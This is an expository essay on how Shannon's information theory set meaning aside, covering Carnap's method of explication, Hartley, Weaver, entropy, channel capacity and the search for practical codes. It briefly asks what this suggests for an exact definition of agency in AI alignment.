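# How Shannon's theory of information left out meaning, and what that suggests for defining agency

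## What it means to make a vague concept exact

In everyday English, "information" can mean news, what somebody knows, what a sentence conveys about the world, or whatever travels along a telephone wire. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, gave the word an exact sense that was useful for designing communication systems but left out what messages mean. His work founded the field of information theory. Four years later two philosophers, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, proposed another exact sense that included meaning, but it has been used far less. Comparing the two cases helps show what people must give up to make a vague concept exact. The same problem has come up for agency, the capacity of a system to act in pursuit of goals. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want an exact definition of agency because they worry about AI systems that pursue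 goals nobody intended.

The everyday senses of "information" are not fully consistent. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) distinguishes information from observation, information conveyed by symbols such as traffic lights, and information conveyed by figures such as inflation rates. Smoke carries information about a fire although nobody sent a message. Ordinary usage does not settle whether a false report contains information, or whether a letter contains any on a second reading. Lombardi, Holik and Vanni (2016) note that the concept is used throughout daily life and science without agreement about its content. Shannon wrote in 1950 that several of the meanings then in circulation would probably prove useful, but that no single one was likely to serve every application (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions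 of Information*, 2005).

### Carnap's method

Carnap, a philosopher who wanted philosophy to meet the standards of the exact sciences, called replacing a vague concept with an exact one *explication*. He introduced the term in 1945 and described the method most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The vague concept is the *explicandum*, and the exact one is the *explicatum*. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, explication begins with informal clarification, which uses examples and explanations to identify the uses of the old word that matter. For instance, when the logician Alfred Tarski gave an exact account of truth in the 1930s, he covered the use of "true" in "true sentence" but not in "true friend." The next step is to give rules for the new concept, often as a definition.

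As Maher (2007) explains in *Explication Defended*, such a definition cannot be false, because it stipulates what the new term means and makes no claim about the old one. An explication can still fail if its author ran two different concepts together at the start, or if the new concept differs too much from the old one to replace it. One word can also have several explicata for different purposes, so nobody has to choose between Shannon's concept and Bar-Hillel and Carnap's as the true account of information.

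Carnap judged an explicatum, the exact concept that replaces a vague one, by four requirements, all of them matters of degree. *Similarity* means that people can use the explicatum in most cases where they used the vague concept. *Exactness* means that explicit rules govern its use and connect it with a system of other concepts. *Fruitfulness* is the number of general statements it makes possible, whether laws in an empirical science or theorems in logic or mathematics. Carnap ranked *simplicity* last and used it to choose among candidates that do well on the other three.

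Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, works through one of Carnap's examples. The explicandum is "warmer", as people judge it by touch, and the explicatum is temperature. The two are similar, because in most cases the thing that feels warmer also has the higher temperature. Temperature is exact, because there are rules for measuring it with a thermometer. It is fruitful, because it appears in laws such as the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and absolute temperature T of an amount of gas n (R is a constant). If a sealed, rigid container of gas is heated from 300 to 360 kelvin, the law predicts that the pressure will rise by a fifth, which nobody could work out from how warm the container feels. Both the law and the rules of measurement are also simple.

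Similarity and fruitfulness can conflict, even in the case of temperature. On a cold morning a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, because metal draws heat from the hand faster, yet a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The concept of temperature fails the test of similarity in this case, but a concept based on how cold things feel would be useless in the gas law. Carnap also gave an example from biology. Ordinary speech counted whales as fish, but zoologists excluded them because a concept of fish without whales was more useful for research. He openly accepted such departures from usage, writing that "considerable differences are permitted".

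Some later philosophers think the mismatch between explicatum and explicandum is more than a trade-off and is part of the purpose of explication, since people would learn nothing new from an explicatum that matched its explicandum perfectly. This makes the method in a sense paradoxical, because without some similarity there would be no reason to say that the new concept concerned the old subject. The loss is small for temperature, because what a hand feels mostly agrees with what a thermometer shows, but it is much greater when the explicatum leaves out the part of the concept people cared about.

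How much similarity to give up therefore depends on the purpose. Pinder, following the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, distinguishes two. Someone who wants better concepts for a science will put fruitfulness first and accept as much similarity as that allows, while someone who wants to understand the old concept will do the reverse. De Benedetto (2023) stresses that exactness also depends on the task, since "in the early evening" is exact enough for a dinner invitation but not for a railway timetable.

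### Strawson's objection

In 1963 the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that explication does not solve philosophical problems. He wrote that offering a scientific concept to someone puzzled by an everyday one served only to "change the subject", like handing a physiology textbook to a person who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder reconstructs the argument behind the phrase with a puzzle about warmth. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of the two people is wrong. So the plate has neither property. For Strawson, a solution must show where this reasoning fails (or why the conclusion is acceptable after all) and explain why it misled anyone. Replacing "warm" and "cold" with temperature removes the puzzle, because the plate has one temperature, and if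 Jessica and Luke disagree about it, at least one of them is mistaken. But the replacement doesn't explain what was wrong with the original argument.

Carnap replied by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but crude for some of them. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices of tissue uses a microtome, an instrument built for cutting them, and no one accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Maher, who defends explication, finds this reply inadequate because the bacteriologist never had a question about the pocketknife, while Strawson's puzzled person does have a question about ordinary language, which a more exact substitute will not answer.

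Carnap had a better argument, which was that many philosophical puzzles arise from ambiguities in ordinary language and that a more precise language exposes them. His work on confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, provides a good case. Two principles about it sound like common sense:

- Evidence confirms any hypothesis that implies it.
- Whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms what the hypothesis implies.

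If E is some evidence and H is an unrelated hypothesis, the statement "E and H" implies E, so by the first principle E confirms "E and H". That statement also implies H, so by the second principle E confirms H. Any statement would then confirm any other. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out this kind of problem in 1945.

Carnap solved this by separating two explicata, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. In one sense, E confirms H if the probability of H given E, P(H | E), exceeds some threshold, say 0.9. In the other, E confirms H if it makes H more probable than before, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Evidence that raises a hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.3 confirms it only in the second sense. The first principle holds, with trivial exceptions, when "confirms" means raising a probability. The second holds when it means passing the threshold, so the argument works only if the word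 changes its sense partway through.

This meets Strawson's standard, since it identifies the mistake and explains why the reasoning looked sound. But the case is favourable because confirmation was already a concept of scientific method, and because Carnap kept the old word and used the new concepts to find out what people had meant by it.

Maher generalises from this kind of use. To find out whether an ordinary sentence S is true, one can construct explicata for its concepts, use them to form an exact sentence S′, and determine whether S′ is true. This does not by itself settle whether S is true, but it helps. Trying to write S′ often shows that S was incomplete. If the explicata have agreed with ordinary usage in other cases, the truth value of S′ is some evidence about S. One can also translate the proof of S′ back into ordinary terms and check whether it is still convincing.

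Maher had tried this on a claim by the French philosopher Jean Nicod, that a law of the form "All F are G" becomes more probable when someone finds a thing that is both F and G. An exact version has to specify the background evidence, which Nicod had left out. Maher proved the exact version false for the case with no background evidence, and found that the proof also made intuitive sense in everyday words.

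Pinder accepts that arguments of this form are plausible but denies that they refute Strawson. They depend on having both the old concept and the new one, whereas Strawson's charge of changing the subject applies only where the new concept has replaced the old. Strawson had also allowed that a constructed concept close to the ordinary one could help, but he thought the help would then come mainly from the accompanying explanation of how the two were related.

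An engineer can use an explicatum, the exact concept, for a technical purpose without having to explain what the everyday word means. But someone who proves a theorem about the explicatum and then draws a conclusion about the explicandum, the vague concept it replaces, needs a separate argument for that step, because the theorem does not cover it.

### From information to agency

Describing Shannon's paper as an explication is a later reading. Shannon did not call it one, and Carnap's full account of the method appeared two years after the paper. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, for example, treats information as an explicandum that can have several explanations, depending on what a theory is for. Carnap and Bar-Hillel did use the term for their own theory. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), they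 set out to find explicata for the amount of information that a sentence carries, and remarked that the prevailing theory of communication deliberately neglected meaning.

The later reading fits Shannon well enough. His explicatum is a quantity, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, as with the toss of a fair coin. Three tosses have 2³ = 8 equally likely outcomes, so they give three bits. As *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) puts it, the information content of a symbol depends only on its probability, however anyone interprets the symbol. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* describes this as a very limited sense of "quantity of information", because it concerns the resources needed to transmit messages. In Carnap's terms, Shannon gave up a good deal of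 similarity to the everyday concept of information.

Agency is at an earlier stage. As a working definition, agency is the capacity of a system to act in pursuit of goals, and a goal is an outcome that the system acts to bring about or maintain. This definition only clarifies the explicandum. A person planning a journey clearly has agency and a falling stone clearly lacks it, but the definition does not settle whether a thermostat, an ant colony or a chess program has it. The subject matter alone does not rule out a more exact definition, since philosophers have explicated concepts as contested as justice, blame and risk (Brun 2016).

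Given what remains after Strawson's objection, the reason for wanting an exact concept matters more. Here the reason is *alignment*, the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Someone who works on alignment wants to know whether a real system will pursue goals, and which ones, so results about an exact concept of agency are useful only if they also apply to that question.

Shannon's concept may have succeeded because he left out meaning, or because of something else, such as the theorems he could prove or the existing engineering problem they applied to. It is also unclear whether an exact concept of agency would need a similar omission. The nearest counterpart to the meaning of a message is the content of a goal. A measure of how strongly a system pursues a goal, whatever the goal is, could give the same score to a loyal assistant and a saboteur, and alignment depends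 on telling them apart.

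## Deciding what to leave out: why Shannon could ignore meaning

### Hartley's cable

Ralph Hartley, another engineer at the American telephone company's Bell Laboratories, had already taken meaning out of information twenty years before Shannon's paper. In *Transmission of Information* (1928), Hartley sought a single scale for comparing telegraph, telephone and picture-transmission systems. He called information "a very elastic term" and began to narrow it by looking at how a sender picks symbols one after another. Each choice rules out the symbols that might have come instead. In the sentence "Apples are red", the first word excludes other fruits, the second points to some property of apples, and the third excludes other colours. Hartley hoped to base his measure on the number of sequences the sender could have chosen.

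The number of symbols available seemed to depend on who was communicating, since two people with no common language have almost none they can use. Hartley called such influences psychological factors, and he removed them by imagining a submarine telegraph cable. An operator sends a message by moving a key among three positions, and a recorder at the far end traces the result on tape. A machine could also set the key by chance, according to which of three pockets a ball rolled into. The key positions are easy to read from the trace on a short cable, but they blur together on a long enough one. They blur in the same way whether the operator or the ball chose the sequence, and someone who knows no Morse code can read the positions as well as an expert can. A trained operator would call the machine's sequence unintelligible, but only because operators have given meanings to just some of the possible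 sequences, and a different code would give meanings to different ones. Hartley concluded that anyone estimating what the cable can carry should "ignore the question of interpretation".

If each selection is among s symbols, n selections allow sⁿ sequences. Hartley did not use this number directly, because each further selection would then count for more than the one before. He granted that something like this happens in conversation, where a single "yes" or "no" at the end of a long discussion can matter a great deal. But a telegraph line carries the second ten-word message as easily as the first. He therefore wanted a measure that grows in proportion to the number of selections, and the logarithm provides one:

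H = log sⁿ = n log s

In the Baudot printing telegraph, for example, each character takes five selections between two current values, so a hundred characters amount to 500 log 2, or 500 bits if the logarithm is to base 2.

In speech, the words already spoken limit which words can sensibly come next. Hartley left this out too, though Shannon later put it back. Hartley regarded it as another matter of interpretation, because a telephone line would transmit the words equally well in any order.

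### Shannon's argument

Shannon set meaning aside in the second paragraph of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He defined the problem of communication as reproducing at one point, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another. He granted that messages frequently have meaning, in that they refer to physical things or ideas, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." His reason was that the system has to work for every message in a set of possible messages, because nobody knows at the time of design which one the sender will choose.

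At this stage Shannon needed only the number of possible messages, which he assumed to be equally likely. He introduced probabilities a few pages later, when he turned to sources that produce some messages more often than others. In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1949) explained that a designer needs these probabilities because a system that cannot handle every message perfectly should handle the most likely ones best.

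Shannon's argument as he wrote it has a gap. The designer doesn't know which message will be sent, but this shows only that the design cannot depend on the meaning of that one message. The designer could still know what every possible message means, and might want to treat some of them differently for that reason. The first sentence of Shannon's paragraph fills the gap by defining success as reproducing the message. The engineer has succeeded if the same letters come out as went in, whatever they meant to the people at either end.

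Suppose a telegraph company sells four ready-made telegrams and sends each as a short string of binary digits:

| Telegram | Probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Happy birthday | 1/2 | 0 |
| Arriving tomorrow | 1/4 | 10 |
| Father died this morning | 1/8 | 110 |
| Send the blue curtains | 1/8 | 111 |

No signal is the beginning of another, so the receiving clerk can always tell where one stops. The average length is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 digits, compared with 2 for four signals of equal length. If the company swaps the meanings of the last two signals, so that 110 stands for the curtains and 111 for the death, it has to give the clerks at both ends a new list. But the average is still 1.75 digits, and the engineer has nothing to redo.

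Swapping the signals for the birthday greeting and the death notice would be a mistake, because the most common telegram would then have a three-digit signal and the average length would rise to 2.5 digits. An engineer who saw only the probabilities, in the middle column of the table, would choose the same signal lengths as one who had read the telegrams.

The example suggests a general test: an aspect of something can be left out if changing only that aspect does not change the answer to the stated problem. The colour of a steel bridge can be left out if the problem is how much weight the bridge can bear, but not if the problem is how hot the steel will get in the sun.

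Meaning can fail the test in the same way. Suppose noise on the line sometimes turns 110 into 111. If every error counts equally, the two telegrams remain interchangeable. But the company might think losing a death notice is far worse than losing an order for curtains, and might add digits to the death notice's signal to protect it. Swapping the meanings would then change the design. Shannon allowed for such cases when he wrote "approximately", since someone has to decide which errors are tolerable. Later in the paper he let the user make that judgement by choosing a distortion measure, a function that scores how bad it is to receive one message instead of another.

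The test also explains why Shannon put back the patterns of language that Hartley had ignored. Hartley asked how much a line can carry, so he didn't need to consider what people usually send over it. Shannon also asked how much capacity a particular source needs, which depends on what that source usually produces. Telegraphers were already using these patterns to shorten messages. Morse code gives E, the most common letter in English, a single dot, and commercial codes replaced common words and phrases with groups of four or five letters.

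### What else went, and what stayed

Along with meaning, Shannon dropped several other things that people care about in a message:

- **Truth.** A false report that a ship has sunk takes up as much of the line as a true one.
- **Importance.** Weaver imagined a choice between two messages, one of them the whole King James Bible and the other the word "Yes". If these are the only possibilities, a single binary digit is enough to indicate either.
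- **The sender's intention.** Shannon counted any random process that produces symbols from a finite set as a source, so Hartley's rolling ball would qualify.
- **The cost of computation.** Shannon asked how well the best possible code could do, however much work it took to encode and decode the messages.

Truth, importance and intention can be left out for the same reason as meaning. The amount of computation needed can be left out only if the problem is to find the theoretical limit. It matters a good deal to an engineer who has to build the equipment, and Weaver pointed out that coding takes longer and longer as the code approaches the ideal. So Shannon's "engineering problem" was narrower than the problem that working engineers faced.

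Shannon kept the set of possible messages and their probabilities, including the way each symbol depends on earlier ones. He also kept the physical facts about the channel, such as noise and the time each symbol takes. In his model of telegraphy, a dot lasts two units of time, a dash four, the space between letters three and the space between words six, and no space may follow another. He calculated from these facts alone that the line can carry at most 0.539 bits per unit of time.

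### Traces of meaning in the statistics

The probabilities of English come from texts that people wrote to say something, so they still reflect meaning to some extent. Shannon showed this, though he did not put it that way, by generating six samples of text that imitated more and more of the statistics of English. The first four use 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a space.

| What the sample takes from English | How it begins |
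|---|---|
| Nothing but the alphabet | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| Frequencies of single letters | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
| Frequencies of letter pairs | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| Frequencies of three-letter groups | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT |
| Frequencies of single words | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD |
| Frequencies of word pairs | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON |

Shannon made the later samples using a book instead of frequency tables. To imitate letter pairs, he opened the book at random and picked a letter, then turned to another page, read until he came to the same letter, and wrote down the one after it. He repeated this with each new letter to produce the text.

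Shannon observed that the samples were reasonably well formed over about twice the range he used to construct them. The last sample used only the frequencies of neighbouring words, yet it contains the ten-word stretch "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought "not at all unreasonable". The order comes from the habits of English writers, who put words together partly because of grammar and partly because of what they want to say. Weaver noted that after "in the event", the next word is quite likely to be "that" and very unlikely to be "elephant".

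An engineer can use these regularities to shorten signals without knowing what causes them. But the regularities are not meaning. The phrase "attack on an English writer" in Shannon's generated text did not report a real attack, and his procedure gave him no way to express a thought of his own.

### Weaver's three levels

Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, did much to make the theory known outside engineering. He divided the problems of communication into three levels:

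- Level A, the technical problem: how accurately can the symbols be transmitted?
- Level B, the semantic problem: how precisely do the transmitted symbols convey the intended meaning?
- Level C, the effectiveness problem: how well does the received meaning lead to the conduct that the sender wanted?

Warren Weaver imagined one man asking another in Polish whether he understands, and the other replying in Japanese that he does. Every sound may arrive perfectly, so communication can succeed at Level A, the accurate transmission of symbols. But neither man can be sure that the other has understood anything, so it may still fail at Level B, the conveying of meaning.

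Shannon's theory directly concerns Level A. Weaver argued that it was also, to a significant degree, a theory of the other two levels, and he wondered whether the division between levels might be artificial. Shannon had claimed that meaning is irrelevant to the engineering, but Weaver pointed out that the engineering may still be relevant to meaning.

Weaver is right that people can understand or act on a message only as far as its symbols get through, so any limit on transmitting symbols also limits what happens at Levels B and C. But that limit doesn't determine how much meaning a given number of symbols can convey. In his own example, the single digit that selects the Bible can convey a great deal, but only to someone who already has the text and knows what the digit stands for.

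The rest of the case relies on analogy. Weaver suggested adding a "semantic receiver" to Shannon's diagram of a communication system, to decode the message a second time by matching it to the audience. He also proposed a source of "semantic noise" that would distort meanings as ordinary noise distorts signals. An audience might have a capacity, as a channel does, so that telling people too much would cause general confusion. And the mathematics of sequences in which each symbol depends on earlier ones might help explain how context affects meaning. Weaver neither defined quantities for these ideas nor proved anything about them. His wording was often tentative, as when he wrote of "the vague feeling" that having more information might mean giving up some meaning, and vice versa. He also acknowledged that a full account of translation between languages would have to consider meaning as well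 as information.

### Objections to leaving meaning out

Robert Fano, who worked on the theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to claim less for it than Weaver did. According to *TMI*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, Fano said that neither he nor Shannon liked the name "information theory" because it suggested a theory about information. He said, "It's the transmission of information, not information." Shannon's own title referred to communication. On Fano's view, leaving out meaning is not a flaw, but there is also no reason to expect the theory to explain what people learn from a message.

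The British physicist Donald MacKay wanted a theory that would explain this. *Information, meaning and physics* (Anta, 2023) describes how he came to the subject through the limits of scientific measurement, where the question is what an observer learns about the world. At a London symposium in 1950, he presented a scheme with several kinds of information. He called Shannon's kind "selective information". Another, which he took from the statistician Ronald Fisher, increases as the variance of a measurement falls.

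Suppose two thermometers both show 20.3 degrees, one with a standard error of 0.1 degrees and the other with a standard error of 1 degree. Both readings take the same number of digits to transmit. But on Fisher's measure, which is the reciprocal of the variance, the first carries 1/0.1² = 100 units of information about the temperature and the second carries 1/1² = 1.

MacKay held that a theory of this kind had "a natural, precise and objectively definable place for the concept of meaning". He represented the description of a physical system as a vector, an arrow in an abstract space, and took the arrow's direction to be the description's meaning. The chapter *What is Information?* credits him with defining information as "a distinction that makes a difference". This doesn't conflict with Shannon's argument, because MacKay was working on a different problem, what an observer learns from a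 reading. That depends on what the reading is about, so he could not leave meaning out. Anta reports that Shannon's theory soon eclipsed MacKay's, and MacKay's collected account of his theory did not appear until 1969.

Two engineers in Madrid, Díaz Nafría and Al Hadithi (2009), made a more direct challenge in *Are “the semantic aspects” actually “irrelevant to the engineering problem”?* They argued that meaning matters even to the design of communication systems. In Shannon's model, they wrote, a good system passes messages on unchanged, and a good engineer is like a postman who delivers letters without reading them. But people understand words partly through the situation, earlier conversations, tone and gesture, and what they and the speaker both know, so the same sentence means something different coming from a police officer than from an actor in a police uniform.

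Díaz Nafría and Al Hadithi drew on the linguistic theory of Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, in which the receiver has to infer what the sender was trying to do. On this view, communication succeeds under three conditions:

- There is little enough noise for the receiver to identify the signal.
- The two people perceive their situation in similar enough ways.
- The code is rich enough to show what the sender is trying to do, as well as what the words refer to.

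Shannon's model covers only the first. The two engineers thought this omission had practical effects. People who know each other well can talk easily by telephone because they can imagine each other's circumstances, while strangers find it harder to form a relationship that way. Mobile phone users often begin a call by saying where they are. The engineers suggested that if the telephone's designers had considered this, they might have put telephones in special places that imitated a shared setting.

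These are illustrations, and Díaz Nafría and Al Hadithi did not test whether telephones have weakened social ties or whether another design would have done better. Their argument also does not show a mistake in Shannon's reasoning, since he defined the problem as reproducing a message and they asked how to help people understand each other. They dispute whether engineers should accept his definition, and his theory cannot settle that. Engineers can supply some of the missing elements by transmitting more, as a video call does with facial expressions and gestures. Shared knowledge is harder, because the two people need to have it before the call begins.

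## Defining the measure and proving that it works

### Three requirements and one formula

With meaning set aside, a message source is just a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Shannon wanted a number, H, for how uncertain someone is about the outcome if they know the probabilities and nothing else. He required three things of it:

- A very small change in the probabilities changes H very little.
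- When all the outcomes are equally likely, H is larger the more of them there are.
- When someone splits a choice into two stages, H for the whole choice equals H for the first stage plus H for the second, weighted by how often the second stage happens.

He illustrated the rule about stages with three outcomes, here called A, B and C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A person could pick among the three at once. Or they could toss a fair coin to decide between A and the other two and, if A loses, pick B with probability 2/3 or C with probability 1/3. The final probabilities are the same either way, so the uncertainty should be too:

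H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3)

Shannon proved that only one formula meets all three requirements:

H = −K Σ p log p

The sum runs over all outcomes, and K is a positive constant that sets the unit. With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Shannon called H the *entropy* of the probabilities because physicists already used a formula of this form for entropy.

The proof starts with equally likely outcomes. Choosing among eight of them amounts to making three choices between two, so H for eight must be three times H for two. Only a logarithm behaves like this and also keeps increasing with the number of outcomes. For unequal probabilities, imagine six tickets in a hat, three marked A, two marked B and one marked C. The uncertainty about which ticket comes out is log 6, or 2.5850 bits. This splits into uncertainty about the letter and uncertainty about which ticket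 with that letter it is. The uncertainty about the ticket is log 3 in half of all draws, log 2 in a third of them and zero in the rest. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty about the letter:

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = log 6 − ½ log 3 − ⅓ log 2 = 2.5850 − 0.7925 − 0.3333 = 1.4592

The entropy is therefore about 1.459 bits. The same method works for any probabilities that are fractions, and the requirement about small changes extends the result to all others.

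After proving the theorem, Shannon wrote that it and its assumptions were "in no way necessary for the present theory" and served mainly to make his definitions plausible. He said the "real justification" of the definitions would "reside in their implications".

The remark makes sense because the three requirements only express what people might expect of a measure of uncertainty, and other measures meet most of them. One is the chance that two independent draws give different outcomes, which is 1 − Σ p². For A, B and C it is 1 − (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/36), or about 0.61. It is exact and simple, and it fails only the rule about stages. We can't tell from the ordinary meaning of "uncertainty" which of the two measures is right. But entropy, unlike the other measure, gives the length of the shortest signals and the greatest speed of a channel. Shannon was proposing to judge his definition by the theorems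 it led to, a test Carnap later called fruitfulness.

### Coding without noise

A simple code for A, B and C uses the signals 0, 10 and 11. Its average length is ½ × 1 + ⅓ × 2 + ⅙ × 2 = 1.5 binary digits per letter, slightly more than the entropy. No code that gives each letter its own signal can do better, but a code for pairs of letters can, if successive letters are independent:

| Pair | Probability | Signal |
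|---|---|---|
| AA | 9/36 | 00 |
| AB | 6/36 | 010 |
| BA | 6/36 | 011 |
| BB | 4/36 | 100 |
| AC | 3/36 | 101 |
| CA | 3/36 | 110 |
| BC | 2/36 | 1110 |
| CB | 2/36 | 11110 |
| CC | 1/36 | 11111 |

This code averages 107/36 digits per pair, or 1.486 per letter. The best code for groups of three averages 1.471. Shannon proved that a code for blocks of N independent letters can always average less than H + 1/N digits per letter, so blocks of 100 are enough to get below 1.47. No code can average less than H, however long the blocks are.

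This is the *noiseless coding theorem*. In general, if a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol and a channel can carry C bits per second, a suitable code can transmit at an average rate as close as desired to C/H symbols per second, and no code can exceed that rate. A line that carries 1,000 binary digits per second could therefore carry nearly 685 of these letters per second, compared with 667 using the simple code.

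The entropy of the four telegrams in the earlier example is 1.75 bits, the same as the average length of their signals, so the telegraph company cannot improve its code. The match is exact because each probability is a power of one half.

The theorem works because the proportions of letters in a long message are predictable. A message of 1,000 letters from the source of A, B and C will almost certainly contain about 500 As, 333 Bs and 167 Cs. Each message with those proportions has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁴⁵⁹. These *typical sequences* are all about equally likely and together have nearly all the probability, so there are about 2¹⁴⁵⁹ of them. That is a tiny fraction of the 3¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 2¹⁵⁸⁵) possible messages. An engineer can number the typical sequences using about 1,459 binary digits each and give longer signals to the other messages, which hardly affect the average length because they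 almost never occur. A message of 1,000 As is actually more probable than any one typical sequence, but there is only one such message, so the source practically never produces it.

In English each letter depends on earlier ones, so Shannon averaged the entropy of the next symbol over everything that might come before it. In *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), John Pierce, an engineer who worked with Shannon at Bell Laboratories, describes a later experiment. Shannon had a person guess the next letter of a printed text and used the guesses to estimate the entropy of English at about 1 bit per character. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the entropy would be 4.75 bits.

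### Coding with noise

Suppose a channel carries binary digits and flips each one with a probability of 11%, so that a 0 arrives as a 1 or a 1 as a 0. If the sender uses both digits equally often, each one sent has an entropy of one bit. Only about half a bit of information per digit gets through, even though 89% of the digits arrive correctly, because the receiver can't tell which ones were flipped.

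Shannon rejected this kind of calculation because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If the channel flipped half of the digits, the other half would still be correct by luck. The calculation would give a rate of half a bit per digit, although the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin.

Shannon subtracted the uncertainty that remains after the digit arrives. A receiver who sees a 0 knows that the sender sent a 0 with probability 0.89 and a 1 with probability 0.11. The entropy of those two probabilities is about 0.5 bits, so only about 0.5 bits get through. This quantity is now known as *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

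I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here X is the digit sent, Y is the digit received, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X once Y is known. When the channel flips half the digits, the mutual information is zero.

Shannon also interpreted the remaining uncertainty as the amount of extra information the receiver needs to correct the message. Suppose an observer can see both ends of the line and sends corrections to the receiver over a separate channel. The corrections have to show which digits are wrong. If 11% of the digits are wrong at random, that takes about half a binary digit for each digit of the message.

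Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the channel. If only a tenth of the digits sent are 1s, it falls to about 0.2 bits per digit. Shannon defined the *capacity* of a channel as the largest mutual information that any choice of input can achieve. This channel reaches its capacity, about 0.5 bits per digit, when the sender uses both digits equally often.

The definition alone does not show that anyone can use the channel reliably at that rate. One way to reduce errors is repetition. If the sender transmits each digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, errors fall from 11% to 3.4%, but the message takes three times as long. Sending each digit five times reduces errors to 1.1%. It seems that reducing errors to almost nothing this way would slow the message almost to a standstill.

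Shannon proved that this is false. According to his *noisy-channel theorem*, a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity with as low an error rate as desired. On the channel that flips 11% of its digits, a code can carry 0.49 message digits per use with an error rate of one in a million, or one in a billion, if its blocks are long enough. Above capacity, the error rate can't be made as low as desired. If the sender tries to convey one message digit per use, at least half a bit of uncertainty per digit will remain with any code.

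His proof uses codes chosen at random. Suppose a block of 1,000 digits carries 400 digits of message. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible messages, and the sender assigns each a random sequence of 1,000 digits as its codeword. The noise flips about 110 digits, so about 2⁵⁰⁰ sequences could plausibly have led to the one that arrives. Since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, the chance that a given wrong codeword is among the plausible ones is about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. Even with 2⁴⁰⁰ wrong codewords, the chance that any of them is plausible is at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The receiver can therefore nearly always identify the right codeword. The noise may sometimes be unusually heavy, but that becomes rarer as blocks get longer.

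This small chance of error is an average over all the codes the sender might have drawn, so at least one code must do that well. The argument works for any rate below capacity because, as blocks get longer, the chance of confusing any two codewords then shrinks faster than the number of codewords grows.

### The long search for usable codes

The proof shows that good codes exist but does not provide a usable one. The sender and receiver in the example would need a list of 2⁴⁰⁰ codewords, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Shannon acknowledged that, apart from some trivial or limiting cases, nobody had explicitly described a series of codes that approached the ideal.

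Shannon did give one small code that was perfect for an artificial channel. The code, devised by his colleague Richard Hamming, uses blocks of seven digits, four for the message and three for checking. If noise corrupts at most one digit in each block, and the eight possibilities (no error, or an error in any of the seven places) are equally likely, the channel's capacity is 4/7 bits per digit. Hamming's code corrects every error and transmits at exactly that rate.

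Ordinary channels were much harder. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) recounts the half-century that engineers spent trying to approach Shannon's limit. For the first few decades, most researchers tried to design codewords that differed in as many places as possible. This produced useful codes but did not lead to the limit. Researchers also had to find codes with enough structure for fast decoding, because a receiver that compares each block with every possible codeword needs about 2ᵏ computations to recover k message digits.

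Much of the work concerned radio-like channels, where engineers measure the gap as the extra signal power a code needs beyond the theoretical minimum. NASA's standard code of the 1970s needed about 78% more power than the minimum. In 1993 three researchers in France, Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima, presented *turbo codes*, in which two decoders repeatedly exchange estimates of each digit. These codes needed only about 17% more power than the minimum. Many specialists assumed the three had made a mistake, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

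The success of turbo codes revived interest in *low-density parity-check codes*, which Robert Gallager had invented by 1962. These codes were too complex for the computers of the time, and researchers largely forgot them for more than thirty years. In simulations, later versions came within about 1% of the minimum power.

In 2008, the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan gave a more complete answer for channels that flip digits. He invented *polar codes* and showed in *Channel polarization* (2008) that they can reach the capacity of any such channel. The work of encoding or decoding a block of N digits grows only in proportion to N log N. According to *A Criterion for Decoding on the BSC* (2022), low-density parity-check codes could already reach capacity on these channels, but their construction involved random choices. Polar codes were the first to reach capacity with both a fixed construction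 and efficient encoding and decoding.

The idea is easiest to see on a channel that loses half its digits and lets the receiver see which are missing. To send two digits u and v, the sender transmits u + v (counting 1 + 1 as 0) and then v. The receiver can work out u only if both arrive, which happens a quarter of the time. A receiver who already knows u can work out v if either arrives, three-quarters of the time. The average chance of recovering a digit is still one half, but the first digit has become harder to recover and the second easier.

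Applying the same step again gives four positions with success rates of 1/16, 7/16, 9/16 and 15/16. After many steps, nearly every position is either almost perfect or almost useless, and about half of them are almost perfect. The sender puts the message in the good positions and fills the others with digits the receiver knows in advance.

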